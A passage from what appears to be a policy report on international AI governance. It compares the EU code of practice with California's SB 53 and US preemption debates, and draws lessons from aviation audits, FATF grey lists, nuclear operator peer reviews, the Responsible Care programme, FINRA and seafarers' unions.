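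Finally, a body can set stricter requirements for members with more resources. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to phase out CFCs. California reserves the strictest duties in SB 53 for developers with large revenues, and the EU code lets smaller firms give less detail in their reports. These allowances keep small developers in business and poor countries in the agreement, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) notes that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

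### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for aircraft certificates and pilot licences. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each country accepts the others' certificates and licences as long as they meet those standards. An airliner registered in Kenya can therefore land in Paris without French officials certifying it again.

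The system depends on every government doing its inspections properly. Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether governments have the necessary laws, employ enough qualified inspectors and fix the problems they find. It publishes the results but can't ground an airline.

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has checked whether foreign countries supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It checks countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. If a country fails, the FAA stops its airlines from adding American routes and stops American airlines from selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation laws. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico during that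 time. The restriction applies to careful airlines as well as careless ones, but it gives all of them a reason to press their government for better inspectors.

Nobody has similar power over the FAA, which approved Boeing's 737 MAX. Other regulators relied heavily on that approval. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China, the EU and many others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the EU's regulator did its own review before letting it fly again.

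Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries' AI regulators, which would copy much of this system. The system's weak point would matter more in AI because most frontier developers are American. The United States could use access to its market to discipline other countries' regulators, while nobody would discipline the US regulator, which would be responsible for most frontier models.

### Money-laundering lists

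The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has no treaty and can't fine anyone. It writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and teams of experts from other countries review how well each country meets them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they fix them. Banks elsewhere then check payments to and from those countries more closely, and some stop dealing with them because the checks cost more than the business is worth.

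Listing seems to reduce the capital entering a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated a large fall, which Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose* puts at an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* reports a smaller fall in banking and capital inflows of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. The smaller estimate is probably more reliable, because a second method, which compared flows just before and after the FATF announced its decisions, also found a drop, of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. But both studies measured capital flows, which can fall without any reduction in money laundering.

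Critics object that poorer countries bear most of this burden. In June 2025, half of the 24 places on the grey list were in Africa. A poor country may lack the trained investigators and computer systems needed to meet the standards. When foreign banks withdraw, families may find it harder to receive money from relatives abroad. In a 2016 review, the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the country stayed off the list because it did well enough in other areas. In October 2024, the FATF said it would concentrate on its own members, rich countries, and countries with large financial sectors, and would give the poorest countries more time before listing them.

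A list of countries with weak AI regulation could go wrong in the same way. Most countries on it would probably be poor and have no frontier developer, so the list would harm them and make almost nobody safer. A body could avoid this by reviewing only countries that host a frontier developer or a large stock of advanced chips, but those countries would also be the best able to resist a bad grade.

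### What Brussels and Sacramento ask of one developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must comply with both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced of these models. The table compares that chapter with SB 53's requirements for large developers.

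| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Risk assessment | Must cover hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation | Must cover catastrophic risks, using thresholds the developer defines |
| Decision to release | Only if the developer finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin | Must follow the developer's own framework |
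| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Reports to officials | A detailed report on each model by its release, with regular updates for the most capable | A summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
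| Publication | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, and a report on each new model, with some redactions |

The EU code requires developers to tell officials much more. A model report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, include random samples from its tests, and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

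California requires more public disclosure from large developers than the EU does. They must publish their frameworks even if officials see no need for it, and publish an explanation of any important change within 30 days. People outside California can read those explanations too, but not the fuller reports that the same companies send to EU officials.

The difference in incident rules could matter a good deal. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and copied its records but hurt nobody, the developer would probably have to report the breach under the EU code within five days of learning that its model was involved, but might never have to report it under SB 53.

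The two regimes would also treat a weakened safety framework differently. A developer in California can drop a promise if it publishes the new text and its reasons. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. The EU code requires a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". Officials could therefore object that the new version falls short, though they might struggle to define that standard exactly.

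Neither regime accepts compliance with the other. SB 53 does let developers follow the incident-reporting standards in a federal law or guidance document instead of California's, if those standards are at least as strict and a state office has approved them. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also breaks California's law. Extending the option to the EU's deadlines would save developers some paperwork without weakening either set of deadlines, provided California kept its 24-hour rule.

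### Who signed the code and what refusal costs

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list doesn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Zhipu.

Refusing to sign the code carries no penalty in itself. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the Act, so signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect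 less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta's refusal suggests the pressure was mild, at least for a company that could afford lawyers to make its own case.

The consequences of refusing depend on how closely the Commission checks. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another sent to more than 30 companies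 that had published no detailed summary of their training data.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The code's lead drafters had already recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and faster hiring at higher pay.

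Signing also gives companies a say in how the code is interpreted, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. In July 2026 the signatories discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has already released a similarly dangerous model. The AI Office said that companies could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Without that limit, one careless company could lower the standard for every signatory.

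### The American fight over state laws

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called preemption. Congress could therefore replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a uniform rule, set a federal minimum that states may exceed, or leave the state laws alone.

The first attempt to override state AI laws was a ten-year ban in a budget bill, which would have put nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president can't cancel state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends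 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts to override these laws so far has been a statute.

Federal pressure may have weakened state rules anyway. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier safety bill was "unfixable". The bill resembled California's law and every member of a House committee supported it, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

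Congress has since moved towards a common minimum. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats had by then won majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the revised version may have a better chance next year.

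Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, points to online safety laws that make websites check users' ages while limiting the personal data they can use to do it, which companies can't easily reconcile. His argument is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state laws are similar. The CCIA also estimates that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

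Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes a long freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", he said in December, in a debate that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. GPT-4 had been the leading model three years earlier.

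### When a wider rule raises the standard

For frontier models, the strictest state law is a better comparison for a proposed federal rule than the average state law, because developers sell the same models in every state. Suppose one state has no rule, a second has a rule of strictness 4, and a third has one of strictness 6. If Congress then passes a rule of strictness 5, it is stricter than the average state law but weaker than the strictest.

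| | No federal law | Uniform federal rule | Federal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model sold everywhere | 6 everywhere | 5 everywhere | 6 everywhere |
| A product that can differ by state | 0, 4 and 6 | 5, 5 and 5 | 5, 5 and 6 |

The uniform rule is stricter than two of the three state laws, but it still lowers the standard for the model. For a product that a company can change from state to state, such as a chatbot's settings for children, the same rule raises the standard in two states and lowers it in one. A federal minimum doesn't lower the standard in either case.

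Stronger enforcement can make up for a weaker rule. A uniform rule of 5 with large fines and expert inspectors might make developers safer than a rule of 6 with a maximum penalty of $1 million. A federal regulator could also use classified information about threats that a state attorney general might not be able to see. If Congress offered strong enforcement in exchange for a slightly weaker text, supporters of state laws would have good reason to accept.

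A federal minimum also requires someone to decide which state laws are stricter. If Congress required developers to report every serious incident within five days, California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger would be stricter, but its 15-day deadline for other incidents would be weaker. A court could compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole, and the two methods would lead to different answers. Clause-by-clause comparison protects the public better but leaves developers with more rules to follow, which the CCIA wants to avoid.

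The same reasoning applies between countries, except that no world parliament can override a national law. A country with a stricter rule has to decide for itself whether to give it up to join a treaty with a uniform rule. Giving it up may be worthwhile if the treaty brings in countries that had no rule, but a treaty that set only a minimum would let the country join and keep its stricter rule.

### Joint testing by government institutes

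Government AI institutes have mostly chosen shared tests. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In late 2025 the network took a new name that drops the word "safety" and emphasises measurement and evaluation. Its members compare methods and test models together, but the network can't order a developer to do anything.

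For the first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, ability to stick to a given text, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters if laws attach consequences to a test. If one laboratory lets a model make ten attempts at a task and another allows only one, the same model may pass a safety threshold in one country and fail it in another.

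A second exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A single government would have found it harder to check the safeguards in all ten languages, because few institutes employ fluent speakers of them all. Neither exercise tested whether governments would act on a bad result.

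Britain and the United States jointly warned about Kimi K3's hacking ability, but neither could make Moonshot withhold the weights. The EU can at least connect such findings to legal duties. The code requires signatories to take account of relevant risk information from the network if the AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose. A joint test could then lead a developer to assess a danger its own staff had missed.

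A network without penalties is easier to join, and its members can agree on measurements even if they disagree about law. It also depends on access to models, and Anthropic denied Britain's institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1. If an American institute had tested that model before release, its British partners could have asked for the findings, but the American institute might have had to keep them confidential.

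### Whether one market's rules spread

A government with a large market may be able to set worldwide rules without a treaty or a network. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies that sell in Europe must follow European rules, and they may apply those rules everywhere if a separate version for other markets would cost too much. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers around the world. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

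Whether the effect works for AI depends on what a company can vary by region. If a developer improves the security around its model weights to satisfy European regulators, Americans benefit too, since a thief could use a stolen copy anywhere. Removing dangerous material from the training data also changes the model for everyone. Release dates are much easier to vary. Suppose, as in the earlier example about fines, that a new model adds $6.5 billion a year to sales, half of which remains after costs, and that Europe accounts for a fifth of the total. A six-week delay for a European risk assessment would cost the developer about $375 million if it applied worldwide but only $75 million if it applied just in Europe, so the developer would save $300 million by releasing the model elsewhere first.

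Companies have already chosen to withhold products from some jurisdictions, as Meta did with its multimodal models in the EU. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be weakest for pacing, where supporters of an international body most want a common rule.

OpenAI offers some evidence on the other side. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the EU code. But a company can match its existing practices to a new rule without changing them. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, before the code existed. SB 53 describes such frameworks as something the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, so at least some of the influence ran from companies to lawmakers.

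The evidence that governments are copying the EU is also mixed. South Korea has passed a law with special requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this law alongside the EU's and California's rules, and says it is too early to tell how any of them will affect risk. Colorado's original law also resembled the EU's high-risk rules, but the state replaced it before a court could test it. The EU has postponed its own high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

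European leaders are seeking a global AI pact rather than relying on their rules to spread on their own. The EU renewed its push for one after the American midterm elections in November 2026, when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss it with the new Congress.

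## What happened when other industries widened their bodies

Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, stockbrokers and seafarers' unions all built bodies to enforce common standards. Some of these bodies grew from one country to many, and others gained the power to impose new penalties. Their records help separate the effects of a body's size from those of its powers.

### Nuclear inspectors in one country and worldwide

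In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year because they realised an accident at any plant could threaten them all. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks whether plants obey the law, while INPO holds them to higher standards that its members help to write.

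INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its teams, which include experts from other companies, evaluate each plant about every two years. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, look for weaknesses in areas such as maintenance and leadership, and give the plant a score from 1 to 5. The company's chief executive hears the findings in person. INPO's president has also shown every plant's score to the companies' chief executives at a closed annual meeting. INPO keeps the scores from the public because it thinks employees would otherwise stop speaking frankly to its inspectors.

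A bad score can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because INPO sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer. American operators also share the cost of large accidents. If the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance, federal law makes every operator contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, so a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, thinks this liability is why the industry created INPO, and says that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

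If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It also makes sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that the company hasn't reported. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case.

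Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than 100 interviews to explain how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island. He considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but he pointed to favourable conditions. As King and Lenox summarise them, there were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC acted as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

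Later figures fit his judgement. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980, whereas the typical reactor is now available more than 93% of the time. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows, and no American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. However, INPO supplied many of these figures, and availability is a better measure of reliability than of safety. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

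INPO and the NRC also missed safety problems. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not yet made. The NRC had declared some of those issues resolved as early as 1978. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO had been evaluating American plants for two decades by then, and it started special reviews for this kind of leak the following year.

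The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed nuclear operators that an accident in one country could damage the industry everywhere. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now includes every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant. INPO operates one of WANO's four regional centres.

| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | American operators | Operators worldwide |
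| Evaluations of each plant | About every two years | About every six years before 2011, every four since |
| Results | Confidential | Confidential |
| Insurance | Results affect premiums at a shared insurer | No worldwide insurer |
| Regulator behind it | The NRC, which can close a plant | None worldwide; national regulators differ |

WANO has weaker means of enforcement than INPO because governments never gave a world regulator the power to close reactors. The IAEA can advise a country on reactor safety but can't order it to fix a plant. So if a WANO team finds a serious weakness, the operator's response depends largely on its own executives and government. Operators in different countries also don't share the cost of accidents the way American operators do. Sharing advice has become harder too, because American export controls now limit which of its documents INPO can pass to WANO.

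The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant belonged to WANO when a tsunami caused meltdowns in three of its reactors in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how operators ran their plants, not on whether the design could survive such a flood. WANO's members then agreed to more frequent reviews that also covered preparation for severe accidents. Japan's operators also created a national body modelled on INPO, which suggests they didn't think WANO was enough.

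Shared reputation and liability gave American operators a reason to inspect one another, and the NRC had the authority to back up the inspections. WANO extended the inspections to other countries, where the NRC has no authority. AI developers would find even INPO's methods harder to copy. In 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies, so one could explain a safety improvement to another without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer lent by a rival for an inspection could learn a good deal about a developer's next model.

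### Chemical companies without penalties

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most Americans didn't distinguish between careful and careless companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

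Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 recommended practices, but it set no targets for pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste but could choose how much to cut and where. King and Lenox pointed out that a company might comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the grade to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for persistent failure but had never done so.

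King and Lenox tested the programme with public records. Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The study covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care's members included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the factories.

A pound of one chemical can do much more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each one by toxicity. They used the amount that a factory could spill before it had to notify the government. If that amount was 1 pound for one chemical and 5,000 pounds for another, a pound of the first counted 5,000 times as much. For each factory, they then calculated

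relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for its size and product.

They put the results on a common scale and averaged them for each company, giving larger factories more weight. A company with a positive score polluted more than similar companies.

Companies with higher scores were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After 1990, members also improved their scores more slowly than non-members. Total weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but Responsible Care doesn't seem to have caused much of the drop, because members improved no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members sped up.

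The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox ran a second test comparing each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had joined or left during those years, so this test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made their emissions look higher by comparison. But neither test found any sign that membership helped.

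King and Lenox suspected that some companies joined to hide poor performance. Careful companies gave the programme a good reputation, and polluters could share it without making the same effort. The association could also protect that reputation by improving public opinion of the industry instead of reducing its pollution. A voluntary AI coalition that checks only whether members have a safety policy could attract careless developers for the same reason.

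The association resisted the findings at first but later changed the programme. A representative said it had modernised its codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association had also replaced the programme's leaders and created a way to discipline members that fell short.

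King thought these changes had probably helped. With Lenox and Ann Terlaak, he found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. His view carries some weight because he had been one of the programme's main critics. But the association changed several things at once, so nobody can say whether the auditors, the discipline or the new leaders caused the improvement.

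Chemical associations in dozens of countries have adopted Responsible Care, but the programme's size did little to improve its members' performance. Members shared a reputation from the start, but apparently improved faster only after outsiders began checking them. Researchers could compare members with non-members because American factories had to publish comparable pollution figures whether or not they joined. They couldn't yet do the same for AI developers, who have no common measure of safety that they must all report.

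### Brokers who can't leave

Membership in a self-regulatory body became compulsory for American stockbrokers in stages. In the mid-1930s brokers had a voluntary association that couldn't discipline anyone effectively. A 1938 law let them form associations under the supervision of the SEC, the federal regulator. Members could refuse to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, which made it expensive to stay out. Some brokers stayed out anyway, and from the 1960s the SEC had to supervise them directly. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory, so brokers could no longer avoid discipline by staying out or resigning. FINRA, the proposed model for an American AI body, took over from the earlier association in 2007.

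FINRA's staff examine brokers' records, follow up on complaints and look for suspicious trades. A broker accused of breaking a rule can settle or go before a hearing panel. If it loses, it can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* shows how often it used its main penalties.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
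| Fines and repaid profits, in millions | $60.7 | $97.9 | $64.4 | $103.2 | $75.6 |
| Compensation to customers, in millions | $25.2 | $47.0 | $26.2 | $7.5 | $24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People barred from the industry | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

Over the five years, FINRA expelled only 19 of its roughly 3,300 member firms but barred 1,102 people. Barring someone punishes the person responsible without closing a firm that thousands of customers may rely on. FINRA also publishes its penalties, unlike INPO. For example, FINRA (2026) reported that it had censured Intesa Sanpaolo IMI Securities and fined it $125,000. Customers can use this information to avoid a broker, which adds to the penalty.

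FINRA's enforcement figures measure how much it punishes brokers, not how honest they are. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported a law firm's count of 431 cases in 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before. The firm counts differently from FINRA, which listed 730 for 2024. Combined fines, compensation and repaid profits rose by 77% to $154 million. But InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reported that the number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10, and compensation to customers fell by 35%. Cases may have fallen because brokers behaved better or because FINRA looked less hard. Lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) saw "a significant reining-in" of its enforcement.

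Executives of small brokers complain that FINRA picks on their firms because they can't afford to fight back. About nine in ten members are small, so most cases would probably involve them even if FINRA had no bias. Still, a large firm can pay for a long defence, so a body that wants quick settlements might well prefer to pursue small ones.

A more serious criticism is that FINRA and its predecessor failed to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest investment fraud in American history from a firm they regularly examined. He had once sat on the predecessor's board. FINRA pointed out that it had no authority over his investment advisory business, where the fraud took place, but a review it commissioned found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the scheme. The SEC missed the fraud too, so neither compulsory membership nor government supervision helped.

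A federal appeals court has also limited FINRA's power to act alone. In 2024 it temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage, before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought a private body probably couldn't lawfully put a company out of business without government review first. FINRA therefore relies on the government for its strongest penalty, since Congress made expulsion severe and SEC review helps make it lawful.

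FINRA's strength comes from its power to expel brokers rather than from its size. It has no worldwide equivalent; the International Organization of Securities Commissions helps national regulators share evidence but can't fine or expel a broker. An AI body with FINRA's legal powers might still struggle to use them. When FINRA expels a broker, customers can choose from thousands of others. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and expelling one could cut off hundreds of millions of users, including government departments. Developers would know that the body was reluctant to expel them.

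### Unions as wide as the market

Companies can undercut one another on wages as well as safety. In *American Shoemakers, 1648–1895*, the labour economist John R. Commons (1909) used the history of shoemaking to explain why unions had to expand to cover the whole market for the goods their members made.

Boston's shoemakers sold to their neighbours in 1648, so a local guild could protect its members by keeping bad shoes out of one town. By 1806, Philadelphia's master shoemakers were also filling orders from places such as Charleston and New Orleans. Their employees had formed a union and raised the pay for a pair of boots made for local customers from $1.40 to $2.75. They couldn't get the same rate for distant orders, because their employers had to compete with shoemakers elsewhere. One employer, John Bedford, said he had lost four customers who spent $4,000 a year because of a pay rise.

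Canals and better roads then opened the market. Wholesalers could buy shoes from towns with lower wages, or have convicts make them for less than half the union's rates. By 1835, pay for a pair of wholesale boots had fallen to about $1.12. The tools had not changed, so Commons blamed the wider market. He argued that it brings in producers with lower standards, who can drag down everyone else's without selling much, because an employer only has to threaten to use them. He called such a producer "a menace rather than an actual competitor".

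In another essay, Commons described a union of dockers on the Great Lakes that grew with its market. Its first agreement, in 1893, covered only Chicago. The next year the union accepted a 20% pay cut in return for an agreement that covered every port on Lakes Michigan and Huron and required employers there to hire only union members. It later won higher pay, and dockers in Cleveland went from earning 9 cents per ton of iron ore unloaded in 1898 to 14 cents in 1900.

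The dockers' union also disciplined its own branches. A branch that held an unauthorised strike faced a $10 fine for the first offence, $25 for the second and expulsion for the third. When ships' firemen, who tended the boilers, struck without permission in 1903, the other branches worked alongside the firemen's replacements, and the strike failed. This discipline made the union's promises more valuable to employers. But the union didn't cover the railways, which paid their yard workers 17 to 20 cents an hour while ship owners paid 50 cents for loading. The railways became serious competitors for the lumber trade.

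### Port inspectors and foreign flags

Shipping is a harder test of Commons's argument because a shipowner can choose which country's labour law to follow. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia, hire a crew from the Philippines and carry goods between China and Germany. Unions call the registration a flag of convenience when the owner has little real connection to the country. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has campaigned against the practice since 1948, according to MarineLink.

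The ITF couldn't stop owners from changing flags, so it tried to make them pay union rates whatever flag their ships flew. An owner signs an agreement on wages and conditions, and ITF inspectors board the ship to check its wage accounts against the agreement. If an owner refuses to sign or underpays the crew, dockers may refuse to load or unload the ship. Each day in port costs the owner money, and the dockers are much harder to replace than a crew far from home.

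ITF's *Fighting for rights* reports that the federation had more than 125 inspectors in over 110 ports across 55 countries in 2023. They carried out 9,530 inspections and recovered about $57 million in unpaid wages. ITF agreements covered more than 357,000 seafarers on flag-of-convenience ships, out of nearly 2 million seafarers worldwide. The ITF recovered $58.1 million the next year (ITF, 2025).

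The number of ships with agreements is harder to establish, but *Flags of Convenience*, an unofficial text, reports that 10,953 flag-of-convenience ships had one in 2022. The ITF estimates that about 30% of the world's 100,000 merchant ships fly these flags, so a little over a third of flag-of-convenience ships may have had an agreement. According to the same text, most of the wages recovered that year came from 3,640 inspections of ships without one. Agreements may therefore improve owners' behaviour, although inspectors probably also choose uncovered ships where they expect trouble.

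The campaign has large gaps. In 2025, the worst year on record, owners abandoned more than 6,000 seafarers on 410 ships (Aivaliotis, 2026, *Record 6,000 sailors abandoned in 2025, mostly by shadow fleets*). A crew counts as abandoned if, for example, the owner hasn't paid it for two months. The ITF recovered $16.5 million, or 64%, of the $25.8 million that owners owed these crews (The Maritime Executive, *Seafarer abandonment is in crisis says ITF calling it a disgrace*).

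Shipping Telegraph's *Nothing short of a disgrace more than 6000 seafarers abandoned in 2025* reports that 337 of the 410 abandoned ships flew flags of convenience. If those flags cover 30% of the fleet, a ship flying one was roughly 11 times as likely to be abandoned as any other ship. Part of the recent rise may come from better reporting, since the ITF reported 400 of the 410 cases. But inspectors can't recover wages from an owner who has disappeared or gone bankrupt, and threatening a boycott has little effect on an owner who no longer wants the ship.

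Boycotts also depend on local law. Dockers have used them effectively in some countries, including Finland and Sweden, but Britain's ban on sympathy strikes stops its dockers from boycotting a ship to help a foreign crew. An owner can therefore avoid some boycotts by choosing its ports carefully. In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled on Viking Line's plan to move a Finnish ferry to the Estonian flag and pay Estonian wages. It held that unions could take action against such a move only to protect jobs or conditions that were really at risk, and only if milder measures wouldn't work.

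Governments have filled part of the gap. Under the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, officials can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious breaches. They must not treat ships from countries outside the convention more favourably, so an owner gains little by choosing such a country's flag. Since 2017 the convention has also required shipowners to have insurance or another guarantee covering up to four months' wages for an abandoned crew. Officials from two regional groups of countries carried out 8,134 inspections focused on wages and contracts in a three-month campaign in late 2024, according to Maritime NZ's *Port State Control inspection campaign promotes fair crew conditions at sea* (2025). The ITF took most of 2023 to do that many.

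The ITF's record supports Commons up to a point. A union in one country couldn't have protected crews whose employers could register their ships elsewhere, and a worldwide federation has recovered a great deal of money for them. But the federation succeeded where dockers or officials could hold up a ship, and it failed many crews whose owners had nothing left to lose. AI employees who organise across companies would lack the dockers' main advantage. A cargo ship has to stop at a port, but a developer can deliver a model over the internet to customers in many countries without any worker there handling it.
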